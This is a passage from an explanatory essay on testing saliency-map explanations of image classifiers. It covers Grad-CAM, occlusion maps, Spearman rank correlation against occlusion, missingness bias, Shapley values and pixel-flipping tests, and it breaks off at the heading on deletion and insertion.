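# Testing saliency-map explanations of image classifiers

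## What a saliency map claims and what there is to test

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one number for each category on a fixed list, such as "boat", "horse" or "aeroplane". A saliency map is a heatmap over the same picture that scores each pixel or region by its claimed importance to one of those numbers. Researchers make these maps because the numbers alone don't show which parts of the picture they depend on. If "boat" gets the highest number, for example, the output doesn't show whether that was because of the hull, the sail or the sea.

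Most studies of saliency maps concern convolutional neural networks. To such a network a photograph is a grid of brightness values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the grid, and each filter produces a *feature map*, a new grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern turned up at each position. A step known as ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets every negative value to zero. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, usually on coarser grids, and respond to larger and more specific things, for instance parts of objects. The last layers boil all this down to a single number $S_c$ for each class $c$, the class score. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

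$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{j} \exp S_j}$$

The probability of "boat" can rise because the boat score rose or because the other scores fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using the raw score. Grad-CAM, described below, uses it too.

Training adjusts an image classifier's filters, which nobody writes by hand, until the network labels example photographs correctly. The filters can come to respond to any pattern that raises accuracy, wherever it appears in the picture. We therefore have to examine each network after training to find out which patterns it relies on, and a saliency map is an attempt to do this for one picture at a time.

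### Ways of making a map

**The plain gradient.** Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier simple enough to read directly, one whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

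Each entry of $w$ is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of this rate across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches this method first but warns that its maps tend to be noisy.

**Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation.** Like the plain gradient, these methods send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels. They differ from it mainly at the ReLU steps. The plain gradient lets the signal through wherever the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), ignores the forward pass at this step and lets the signal through wherever the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity*,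 by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), introduced Guided Backpropagation as a variant of Deconvolution that requires both the ReLU's input and the signal to be positive. Its pictures have crisp outlines and look very good. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that there is no justification for why this double condition should work.

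Class Activation Mapping (CAM), from Zhou and colleagues, starts from the last feature maps instead of the pixels. It needs a network that averages each of those feature maps down to a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Such a network already has a weight for each pair of feature map and class, so adding up the feature maps with a class's weights gives a heatmap for that class. To use CAM on a network without this structure, researchers have to replace layers and retrain, so they end up explaining a different network from the one they started with.

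Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that restriction by computing the weights from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $S_c$ is, as before, the score of class $c$ before softmax, $A^k$ is feature map number $k$ in the chosen layer, $A_{ij}^k$ is its value in cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The derivative is the rate at which the class score would change if that one value went up a little. Averaging over all cells leaves one weight $\alpha_k^c$ for the whole feature map, positive if more of its pattern would tend to raise the score and negative if more would lower it. The heatmap is then

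$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

In each cell, Grad-CAM multiplies every feature map's value by its weight, adds up the products, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0. Suppose one feature map responds to ripples and has weight 0.8 for "boat", and another responds to grass and has weight −0.5. A cell with ripple value 2 and grass value 1 gets 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and shows up warm. A cell with ripple value 0 and grass value 3 gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the map to show only evidence for the class, and found that without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread onto other things in the picture.

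In a network with the architecture CAM requires, the derivative equals the CAM weight divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display cancels the constant $Z$, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM map with its negative values set to zero. Both methods produce coarse maps. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 input.

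Selvaraju and colleagues got the detail back with **Guided Grad-CAM**, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. In their example photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Guided Backpropagation outlines both animals whichever one the user asks about. When the user asks about the cat, Grad-CAM puts a warm-colored blob on it, and the product of the two maps shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

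Perturbation methods alter the picture, run the classifier again and measure how the score changes. The simplest version covers one patch at a time and produces an occlusion map. LIME (2016) hides many random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. These methods don't need access to the network's internals, but they must run the classifier again for every altered picture. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which Selvaraju and colleagues say typically takes an order of magnitude less computation.

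### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. For a photograph of a sailing boat on a lake, an accurate saliency map would mark the water, even though this would look wrong to almost everyone. If the map marked the boat instead, it would look right, but readers would wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to the shape of boats and would be unprepared when it fails on a boat on a trailer.

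Some image classifiers use the background as evidence for an object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of small hand-crafted texture measurements to a linear model. The other was a deep network. The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score. For "boat", the Fisher vector maps highlighted the water at the bottom of the picture, while the deep network's maps followed the outline of the boat. Average precision for that class was 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20% for the deep network, but nobody could have learned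 about the water from those scores. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the deep network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat", while the Fisher vector model classified the picture as "aeroplane".

The evidence for the role of water calls for some caution, since much of it consists of heatmaps, whose reliability is in question. The shipwreck also supports it, but it is a single picture. The same team had better evidence on the class "horse". The heatmaps highlighted a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model's horse score dropped markedly, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

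The boat example separates questions that people often confuse. One is whether the map is *faithful*, meaning how well it reflects what the classifier used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, says the map should identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. So a map can fail by leaving out some of the water or by including the sky. Selvaraju and colleagues ask only that a map be accurate for the image at hand and its close neighbours, since a completely faithful explanation would describe the entire network, and nobody could read it.

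*Plausibility* is how reasonable the map looks to a person. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the usual way to score it, which is to count how many of the map's important pixels fall inside a region that a person drew around the object. This count does not involve the classifier. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine an X-ray classifier trained on pictures in which every tumour case has a small cross at the bottom. A correct map would highlight the cross, so a doctor would rate it poorly. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), an applied paper that uses Grad-CAM on hand signs, likewise does not treat visual plausibility as proof of faithfulness and runs a separate test.

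Plausible maps can also be faithful. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) recorded where people directed their attention in pictures and scored those records as though they were saliency maps. For image classifiers, the human maps were less faithful than computed ones. For object detectors, which also have to locate each object, the human maps were more faithful in most cases, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked. How well plausibility indicates faithfulness depends on whether the system relies on the same evidence as people do, which is usually what someone consults the map to learn.

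Whether the map is also useful to a person depends on the person and the job. Selvaraju and colleagues list several jobs: finding the failures of a weak system, setting the right level of trust in a competent one, and learning from a system that outperforms people. As an example of the first, they trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine, and its accuracy dropped to 82% at test time. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the team checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. A simple count of the pictures would have exposed the same imbalance, but the team checked only after seeing the maps.

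A saliency map can be faithful without being useful, for example if it is a scatter of pixels that nobody can interpret. An unfaithful map may still help if it gets people to look more closely at the photograph.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the correct saliency map for a trained network and an ordinary photograph, so researchers can't test a map in the natural way, by comparing it with the correct one. They can read every number in the network, but those numbers are the network itself, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that treating a system as its own explanation defeats the purpose of explaining it.

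People cannot supply the correct map either. They can outline the boat in the photograph, but that outline doesn't depend on the classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the true explanation of an answer depends on both the image $x$ and the classifier $f$, whereas comparing a map with a human outline holds it to a standard that depends only on $x$ and the correct label $y$. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had the true explanation would not need a method for producing one. Domeniconi and colleagues go further and call the correct map "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world data, because it varies with the shortcuts a particular network learned in training, and nobody knows those beforehand.

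So when a map marks the water, either the method has failed or the classifier really relies on the water. Mucsányi and colleagues see no way to tell which by inspecting the map.

The word "importance" can also mean different things. The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a slight change, an occlusion map measures how much the score drops when a patch is hidden, and relevance propagation divides up the score itself. These quantities can disagree without any of them being wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this with a network that played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Relevance maps marked the ball. Gradient maps marked the area around it, which the team interpreted as the places where the ball would have to be to change the network's output the most. Both maps describe the network correctly, so anyone writing an answer key would first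 have to choose between them.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by building artificial images in which they control what carries information. For ordinary photographs, they have to measure something else and argue that it can substitute for correctness. The 2016 Grad-CAM work used three such substitutes, in the long paper and in a short companion, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016). The team measured whether the maps agreed with occlusion maps. To test class discrimination, they showed people a map made for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object it depicted. They also showed people maps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on pictures that both networks had classified correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable.

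These substitutes are proxies for different properties. The trust ratings bear on usefulness, and a persuasive but unfaithful map could in principle do well on them. The naming task mixes faithfulness with plausibility. If a classifier recognizes boats by the surrounding water, its faithful map for "boat" in a photograph of a boat and a duck on a lake marks the lake. A person asked whether the map depicts the boat or the duck then has little to go on, so the map scores poorly even though it is faithful. Agreement with occlusion comes closest to faithfulness, because it compares the map with changes in the classifier's own scores when parts of the picture are covered.

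## Agreement with occlusion maps

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier recognised the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded how the classifier's output changed, producing an occlusion map. Because each value in an occlusion map comes from an experiment on the classifier, researchers later used these maps to evaluate saliency maps made by other methods.

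### Making the map

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched image $x$ and note the class score $S_c(x)$.
2. Put a grey square over the top left corner.
3. Run the classifier on the covered image $x^{(i)}$ and note the new score $S_c(x^{(i)})$.
4. Store the fall, $R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x^{(i)})$, at the square's position $i$.
5. Restore the covered pixels, move the square along by a fixed number of pixels (the stride), and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the square has visited the whole image.
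6. Draw the stored falls as a heatmap.

A large positive $R_i$ means the class score fell sharply when the square covered that spot. Where $R_i$ is negative, covering the spot raised the score. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that such regions may contain another class that the network confuses with this one.

Zeiler and Fergus showed occlusion results for three photographs, using an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet and trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the occluding square covered the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the most active feature map responded to faces,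 but the answer depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class rather than its raw score, so part of the drop for "pomeranian" may have come from a rise in the score for "tennis ball".

They also used the square to check their other method, Deconvolution, which had given them a picture of the structure that excited the most active feature map. When the square covered that structure in the photograph, the feature map's activity fell sharply, which they took as evidence that the Deconvolution pictures were genuine.

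The procedure is slow. On a 224 × 224 picture, moving the square one pixel at a time to visit every pixel takes 50,176 runs of the classifier. A stride of 16 pixels reduces this to 196.

### Comparing two orderings

Selvaraju and colleagues needed a reference map for their faithfulness test and called occlusion an "obvious choice". In their short Grad-CAM paper, they describe the comparison as a rank correlation between patch intensities. It ranks the patches by how much the score falls when each is hidden, ranks them again by how brightly the saliency map marks them, and measures how well the two rankings agree.

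Ranks are convenient for comparing the two maps because the maps have different units. Occlusion values are measured in points of class score, while Grad-CAM values have no natural scale. Rescaling a map does not change the ranks as long as it keeps the patches in the same order.

The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of patch $i$, and $n$ the number of patches. If no two patches tie,

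$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The coefficient $\rho$ is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. When patches tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two sets of ranks.

Suppose an image has six patches, and covering them one at a time lowers the class score by 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0. Two saliency maps rank the same patches as follows.

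| Patch | Fall in score | Rank by occlusion | Rank in map A | $d^2$ for A | Rank in map B | $d^2$ for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

For map A the squares add up to 20, so $\rho = 1 - 120/210 = 0.43$. For map B they add up to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$.

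Most people would prefer map A. It ranks the two patches that matter first and second, then misorders four that hardly matter. Map B ranks a minor patch first and the most important one third. The top two patches of map A account for 79% of the total fall (0.65 of 0.82 points), and those of map B for 43%. But Spearman's coefficient gives as much weight to a mistake in the order of unimportant patches as to one in the order of important patches. This problem is likely to be worse in an ordinary photograph, which has many more patches. Most of them may be sky, grass or wall, with falls so small that their order is close to chance.

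### The Grad-CAM result

Selvaraju and colleagues computed the correlation for 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 validation set and averaged it for each method. The comparison includes contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP), by Zhang and colleagues (2016), which passes a probability down through the network from the chosen class and subtracts the result for the opposite answer.

| Method | Mean rank correlation with occlusion |
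|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

The team concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than the earlier methods. The figures support that as a ranking of these five methods on these images, but they don't show that Grad-CAM maps agree closely with occlusion maps. If the two sets of values followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.261 would mean that the maps agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59% of the time. Guided Backpropagation would agree 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

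Some of the gaps may be too small to mean anything. The passage that reports the average correlations doesn't give their spread across images. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, each average would have a standard error of about 0.006. The gap of 0.093 between Guided Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the gap of 0.007 between Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM would be weak evidence of a difference without an image-by-image comparison.

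It is also unclear whether the correlations are directly comparable. That part of the paper uses AlexNet and VGG-16, both fine-tuned on VOC 2007, and the passage doesn't say which network the correlations belong to. CAM needs an altered and retrained network, so its 0.208 can't come from quite the same classifier as the other figures. Zero may also be too low a baseline. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a fixed blob in the centre of every image, made without the classifier, might well correlate positively with occlusion. The comparison had no such control.

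Low correlations can also occur when the saliency maps highlight the right object. The order of unimportant patches is noisy. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so all the patches that count against the class tie at the bottom, whereas a signed occlusion map ranks them. Grad-CAM can't reproduce that ranking even if its weights are perfect. An average correlation of 0.25 could therefore come from maps that highlight the right object but scramble the order of the background patches, or from maps that often miss the object.

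### The size, stride and colour of the cover

An occlusion map depends on choices that have nothing to do with the classifier, such as the size of the square. In their appendix, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels on the tiger cat picture and preferred 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That is a judgement about appearance, so a reference meant to measure faithfulness also slightly reflects plausibility. They don't state that the correlations use the same size. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered a single picture with grey squares of several sizes, and the maps focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. A saliency map that agreed well with one of these references would agree less well with another.

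If the stride is long, a wheel can lie on the border between two positions of the square, so that neither position hides all of it. If the stride is short, neighbouring positions cover nearly the same pixels. Two 35 × 35 squares one pixel apart, for example, share 97% of their area. The map then has thousands of values but far fewer independent measurements, and the overlap makes it smooth. Using a smooth map as the reference could favour smooth maps such as Grad-CAM over the finely scattered maps of Guided Backpropagation. This can't fully explain the 2016 figures, though, because Guided Grad-CAM scored highest and is as fine-grained as Guided Backpropagation.

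The colour of the square also affects the map. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training picture from every input, which puts a mid-grey square close to zero, but such a square still removes different information in different places. Over grey water it hides the ripples and leaves the colour, while over a red hull it hides both texture and colour. Other researchers fill the square differently. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version by Zhou and colleagues with random pixel values, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) mentions filling the gap with content from a generative model. On brain scans, researchers often use black, but some patches are already black. Covering those patches changes nothing, so they come out as unimportant even if the classifier relies on them.

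The best evidence on the effect of fill colour concerns LIME, which hides many regions at once. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) made LIME explanations of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, with eight different fill colours. They then compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The overlap was almost as low as between random explanations. An occlusion map probably depends less on the colour because it hides much less of the picture at a time, but this shouldn't be assumed.

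A researcher can check whether the ranking depends on the occlusion settings by repeating the comparison with several patch sizes, strides and fills. If Grad-CAM correlates better than Guided Backpropagation with every resulting occlusion map, the choice of settings doesn't explain the result. Selvaraju and colleagues published one set of correlations, so their ranking hasn't been checked this way.

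### Evidence that works together

Covering one patch at a time measures how much the classifier's score drops when everything else stays visible. This goes wrong when patches interact, as they may when two patches carry equal evidence for "boat", such as one showing the hull and the other the sail.

If the class score is the larger of the two amounts, either the hull or the sail is enough to keep it at 1. Covering only one of them therefore doesn't lower the score. The occlusion map assigns zero to both patches, as it does to the sky, although covering both would reduce the score to zero. A saliency map that correctly marks the hull and sail is then penalized for disagreeing with the occlusion map.

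If the score is the smaller of the two amounts, the classifier needs both patches, hull and sail. Covering either one takes the score from 1 to 0, so each patch gets full credit and the credits add up to 2 for a score of 1. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the credits, so this double counting matters only when it changes the ranking, as it does if a third patch adds, say, 0.7 on its own. Occlusion ranks that patch last of the three, even though hull and sail together add only 1, an average of 0.5 each.

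Ancona and colleagues encountered the problem of joint effects in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the image changes gradually from blank to complete, gave high importance to the empty middle of the digit. An occlusion map made by covering one pixel at a time did not. When the team removed pixels in each map's order of importance, the occlusion map's pixels had more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels those chosen by Integrated Gradients had more. The team's explanation was that each pixel in the middle matters little alone, but several together matter a lot.

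A larger square helps if the interacting patches lie side by side. For patches further apart, the standard alternative is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Let $v(A)$ be the class score when only the patches in the set $A$ are visible. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives the formula for the credit of patch $i$ out of $n$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr)$$

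Here $N$ is the set of all patches. If we start from a fully covered picture and uncover the patches one at a time, the Shapley value of a patch is the average rise in the score when that patch appears, taken over all possible orders. An occlusion map keeps only the term of the sum in which the patch appears last.

The first patch to appear, hull or sail, gets the whole point if either is enough, and the second gets it if the classifier needs both. Each patch appears first half of the time, so each gets an average credit of 0.5 in either case, and the credits add up to the score. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same argument about language models, stating that when two parts play an identical role and only one is necessary, removing them one at a time gives each zero credit, while the Shapley value gives them equal credit above zero.

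The error is smaller when duplicates are imperfect, as real ones usually are. *TempShap* (2026), a study of time-series forecasting, planted two equally noisy copies of one signal among the inputs. Removing one input at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value, while a Shapley method credited the pair with approximately all of it. When the correlation between the two inputs was only 0.20, the methods' results were indistinguishable. The error therefore seems specific to redundant evidence. Objects with repeated parts, such as two eyes or four wheels, suggest that a typical photograph contains some redundant evidence, but how much is an empirical question.

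Shapley values are an imperfect replacement for occlusion as the reference. They give hull and sail 0.5 each whether the classifier needs both patches or either one is enough, while occluding the patches singly and together would distinguish the two cases. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can get a positive Shapley value even when it is redundant given all the others. Whether that is a fault depends on the aim, which may be to find the patches the classifier uses or only those that would change its output if removed. Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical, because a picture of 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ possible sets of visible patches. Researchers therefore approximate them, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) does for deep networks.

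I think the most serious objection is that most terms in the Shapley sum involve pictures with a large part covered, and classifiers can behave oddly on such pictures.

### Pictures the classifier has never met

A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Its class score may fall because the content under the square is missing or because the square adds a flat colour and sharp edges, but occlusion maps attribute the entire fall to the missing content.

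Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches and gave the results to ResNet-50. When they blacked out a random half of each picture, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable description of the black squares, but not of the picture beneath them. With only a quarter of the picture blacked out, the network's new answers were already largely unrelated in meaning to its original ones. It also changed its answers quickly when the team removed the least salient patches first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence.

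The bias did not depend much on the network or the colour used to cover the patches. It also appeared with VGG-16, the kind of network in the Grad-CAM experiments, and with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels in place of black. Very large patches reduced the bias, as did blurring the patches instead of painting over them. But a blurred patch still shows some of its content, and the team could roughly make out the class of a completely blurred picture.

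These results count less against occlusion maps than against methods that cover much of the picture, because a single 35 × 35 square hides only 2.4% of a 224 × 224 image. Rank correlation also gives some protection, since the order of the patches would stay the same if the square's own effect lowered the score equally at every position. The order can change when that effect depends on position. For example, the square's edges stand out against a smooth sky and disappear in a hedge, so a patch of sky may rank above a patch of hedge for that reason alone. In the background, where the real drops in score are tiny, a small distortion is enough to change the order, and Spearman's coefficient gives those ranks the same weight as any others.

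Shapley values account for interactions but increase this bias. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) separates two choices in every removal-based method: how to remove a feature and how to summarise the effects of removal. Occlusion and Shapley values summarise the effects differently, but both need a way to remove a patch from the image.

The problem has survived the move to newer networks. Vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and process them as a set of vectors called tokens, suffer less from it. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, a small vision transformer coped with black patches much better than ResNet-50 did, and better still when the team left out the tokens of the removed patches altogether. But Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in transformers trained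 on medical images. In one case the classifier correctly answered "tumor" for a brain scan and switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts, with the tumour still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer on covered and on clean pictures:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of covered pictures that get answer $c$ and $q(c)$ the share of clean ones. The result is zero if covering leaves the shares unchanged. Their remedy is a small linear correction of the classifier's outputs, one of several remedies that matter more for tests that remove many pixels.

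### A saliency method as the standard

Occlusion is also a way to make saliency maps, so the test scores one method by how closely it matches another. A map is certain to score 1 only if it ranks the patches in the same order as the occlusion map. If a method described the classifier better than occlusion does, for instance by marking both hull and sail when either alone is enough for the classification, the test would count the improvement as an error.

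Ancona and colleagues showed that whether a map agrees with occlusion depends on how many pixels are removed at once. In their terms, a map satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every set of $n$ pixels, the map's values for those pixels add up to the fall in the score when all $n$ are removed together. When $n = 1$, this is agreement with single-pixel occlusion, so an occlusion map passes by construction. When $n$ is the number of pixels in the image, Integrated Gradients passes by construction. They proved that none of the methods they studied can pass for every $n$ unless the network behaves like a weighted sum.

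They then measured how close each method comes to passing. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size and correlated the sum of each set's attributions with the fall in the network's output when the set was removed. In every experiment, including one with Inception V3 on ImageNet pictures, the correlation for occlusion was highest for single features and declined steadily as the sets grew. So a test based on single patches favours methods that score patches one at a time, while a test based on large sets favours other methods.

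Two correct maps can rank the inputs in opposite orders, giving a rank correlation of −1. Ancona and colleagues give the example of the total value of two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the second ranks higher, which is right if the question is where to put the next dollar. Removing each investment in turn, as occlusion does, lowers the total by 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the first ranks higher, which is right if the question is where the money came from.

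Gradient and occlusion maps can also disagree because a network's score may rise with the evidence up to a ceiling and then stay flat. At the ceiling the gradient is zero, although removing the evidence would lower the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats this as a fault in the gradient, on the principle that a feature must get some credit if changing it alone changes the output. The paper finds that Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation violate this principle too. Occlusion satisfies it for whatever the square covers. A reader who accepts the principle can therefore see Guided Backpropagation's last place in the Grad-CAM comparison as deserved, but a reader interested only in the effect of slight changes need not.

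Grad-CAM doesn't cover any part of the image, so its maps wouldn't automatically match occlusion maps. When they do match, that is some evidence for both methods. But the evidence is about a particular kind of change to the input, and *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that perturbation results hold for "the exact subset and modification" and don't carry over to every other change.

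### What researchers compute for vision transformers

Leaving out one token at a time would produce an occlusion map for a vision transformer without requiring a choice of fill colour. But recent studies of these networks tend to use other scores, some of which are still based on correlation.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) proposes a coefficient, SaCo, that also runs from −1 to 1 but weighs some mistakes more than others. It divides the pixels into groups by their importance in the map and compares the groups in pairs. If the group with the higher importance has the smaller effect on the output, the coefficient goes down by the gap in importance between them. Suppose the six patches of the earlier example are the groups, and map A gives patches 1 and 2 the values 0.50 and 0.40, and patches 6, 5, 4 and 3 the values 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Six pairs are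 in the wrong order, but their gaps add up to only 0.10, against 3.50 for the nine pairs in the right order, so the shuffled background hardly affects the result. However, because the weights come from the map's own values, stretching a map's contrast can change its SaCo but not its rank correlation.

*DeepFaith*, a 2025 framework for generating explanations, reports ten measures on ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer. One measure, Faithfulness Correlation, removes random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total importance with the change in the output. Occlusion maps scored only 0.007 and 0.023 on two of the classifiers. A map can thus record the effect of removing single patches exactly and still give almost no information about the effect of removing groups, much as Ancona and colleagues found.

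*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also uses Spearman's coefficient, but it correlates heatmaps with the labelled defects on silicon wafers rather than with occlusion maps. Over 594 samples per network, the coefficient is 0.318 for a small vision transformer and less than 0.05 for three other networks. The 0.318 correlation is higher than any in the Grad-CAM comparison, but it measures whether the heatmap lies on the defects, regardless of what the classifier relied on, and according to the study it is not a measure of faithfulness.

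Researchers now more commonly remove patches one after another without putting them back. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blacks out all 196 of a picture's patches in the order the map ranks them, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) likewise uses deletion and insertion tests. These tests give the most weight to the top-ranked patches, where Spearman's coefficient is weakest, but they also give the classifier pictures much less like those it was trained on.

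## Removing many pixels: deletion, insertion and retraining tests

An occlusion map is made by covering one patch at a time, so it misses the combined effect of covering several. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) destroyed regions of a photograph one after another, without restoring the earlier ones. They followed the order in which a saliency map ranked the regions and recorded the class score after each step. If the map ranks the regions that matter most to the classifier first, the score falls early.

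### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues had already done this with two-valued pixels, switching each one to its other value, and the name "pixel flipping" stuck. For colour photographs the procedure is:

1. Divide the picture into small regions and sort them by the map's values, highest first.
2. Record the class score $f(x^{(0)})$ of the intact picture.
3. Overwrite the top region with random colours and record the new score.
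4. Overwrite the next region as well, record the score again, and continue for $L$ regions.
5. Average the falls over all steps and all pictures.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture with its $k$ top regions destroyed, and the angle brackets stand for the average over pictures. A larger area means a steeper fall. Other papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), compute the area under the curve instead, so a smaller area is better.

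Samek and colleagues divided each picture into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the first 100, or 15.7% of the picture, with random colours. They did this ten times, with new random colours each time, on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. They used two classifiers, a standard ImageNet network of the AlexNet type and a network that recognises scenes. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best on all three collections, Deconvolution came second, and the plain gradient came last. On the scene collection SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order.

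Several members of the team had also invented relevance propagation. They argue that the test doesn't favour it, because the procedure doesn't require a map's values to add up to the class score. That is true, but the procedure defines importance as the effect of destroying a region, while the gradient measures the effect of a slight change. The team acknowledges that this puts the gradient at a disadvantage.

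### Deletion and insertion

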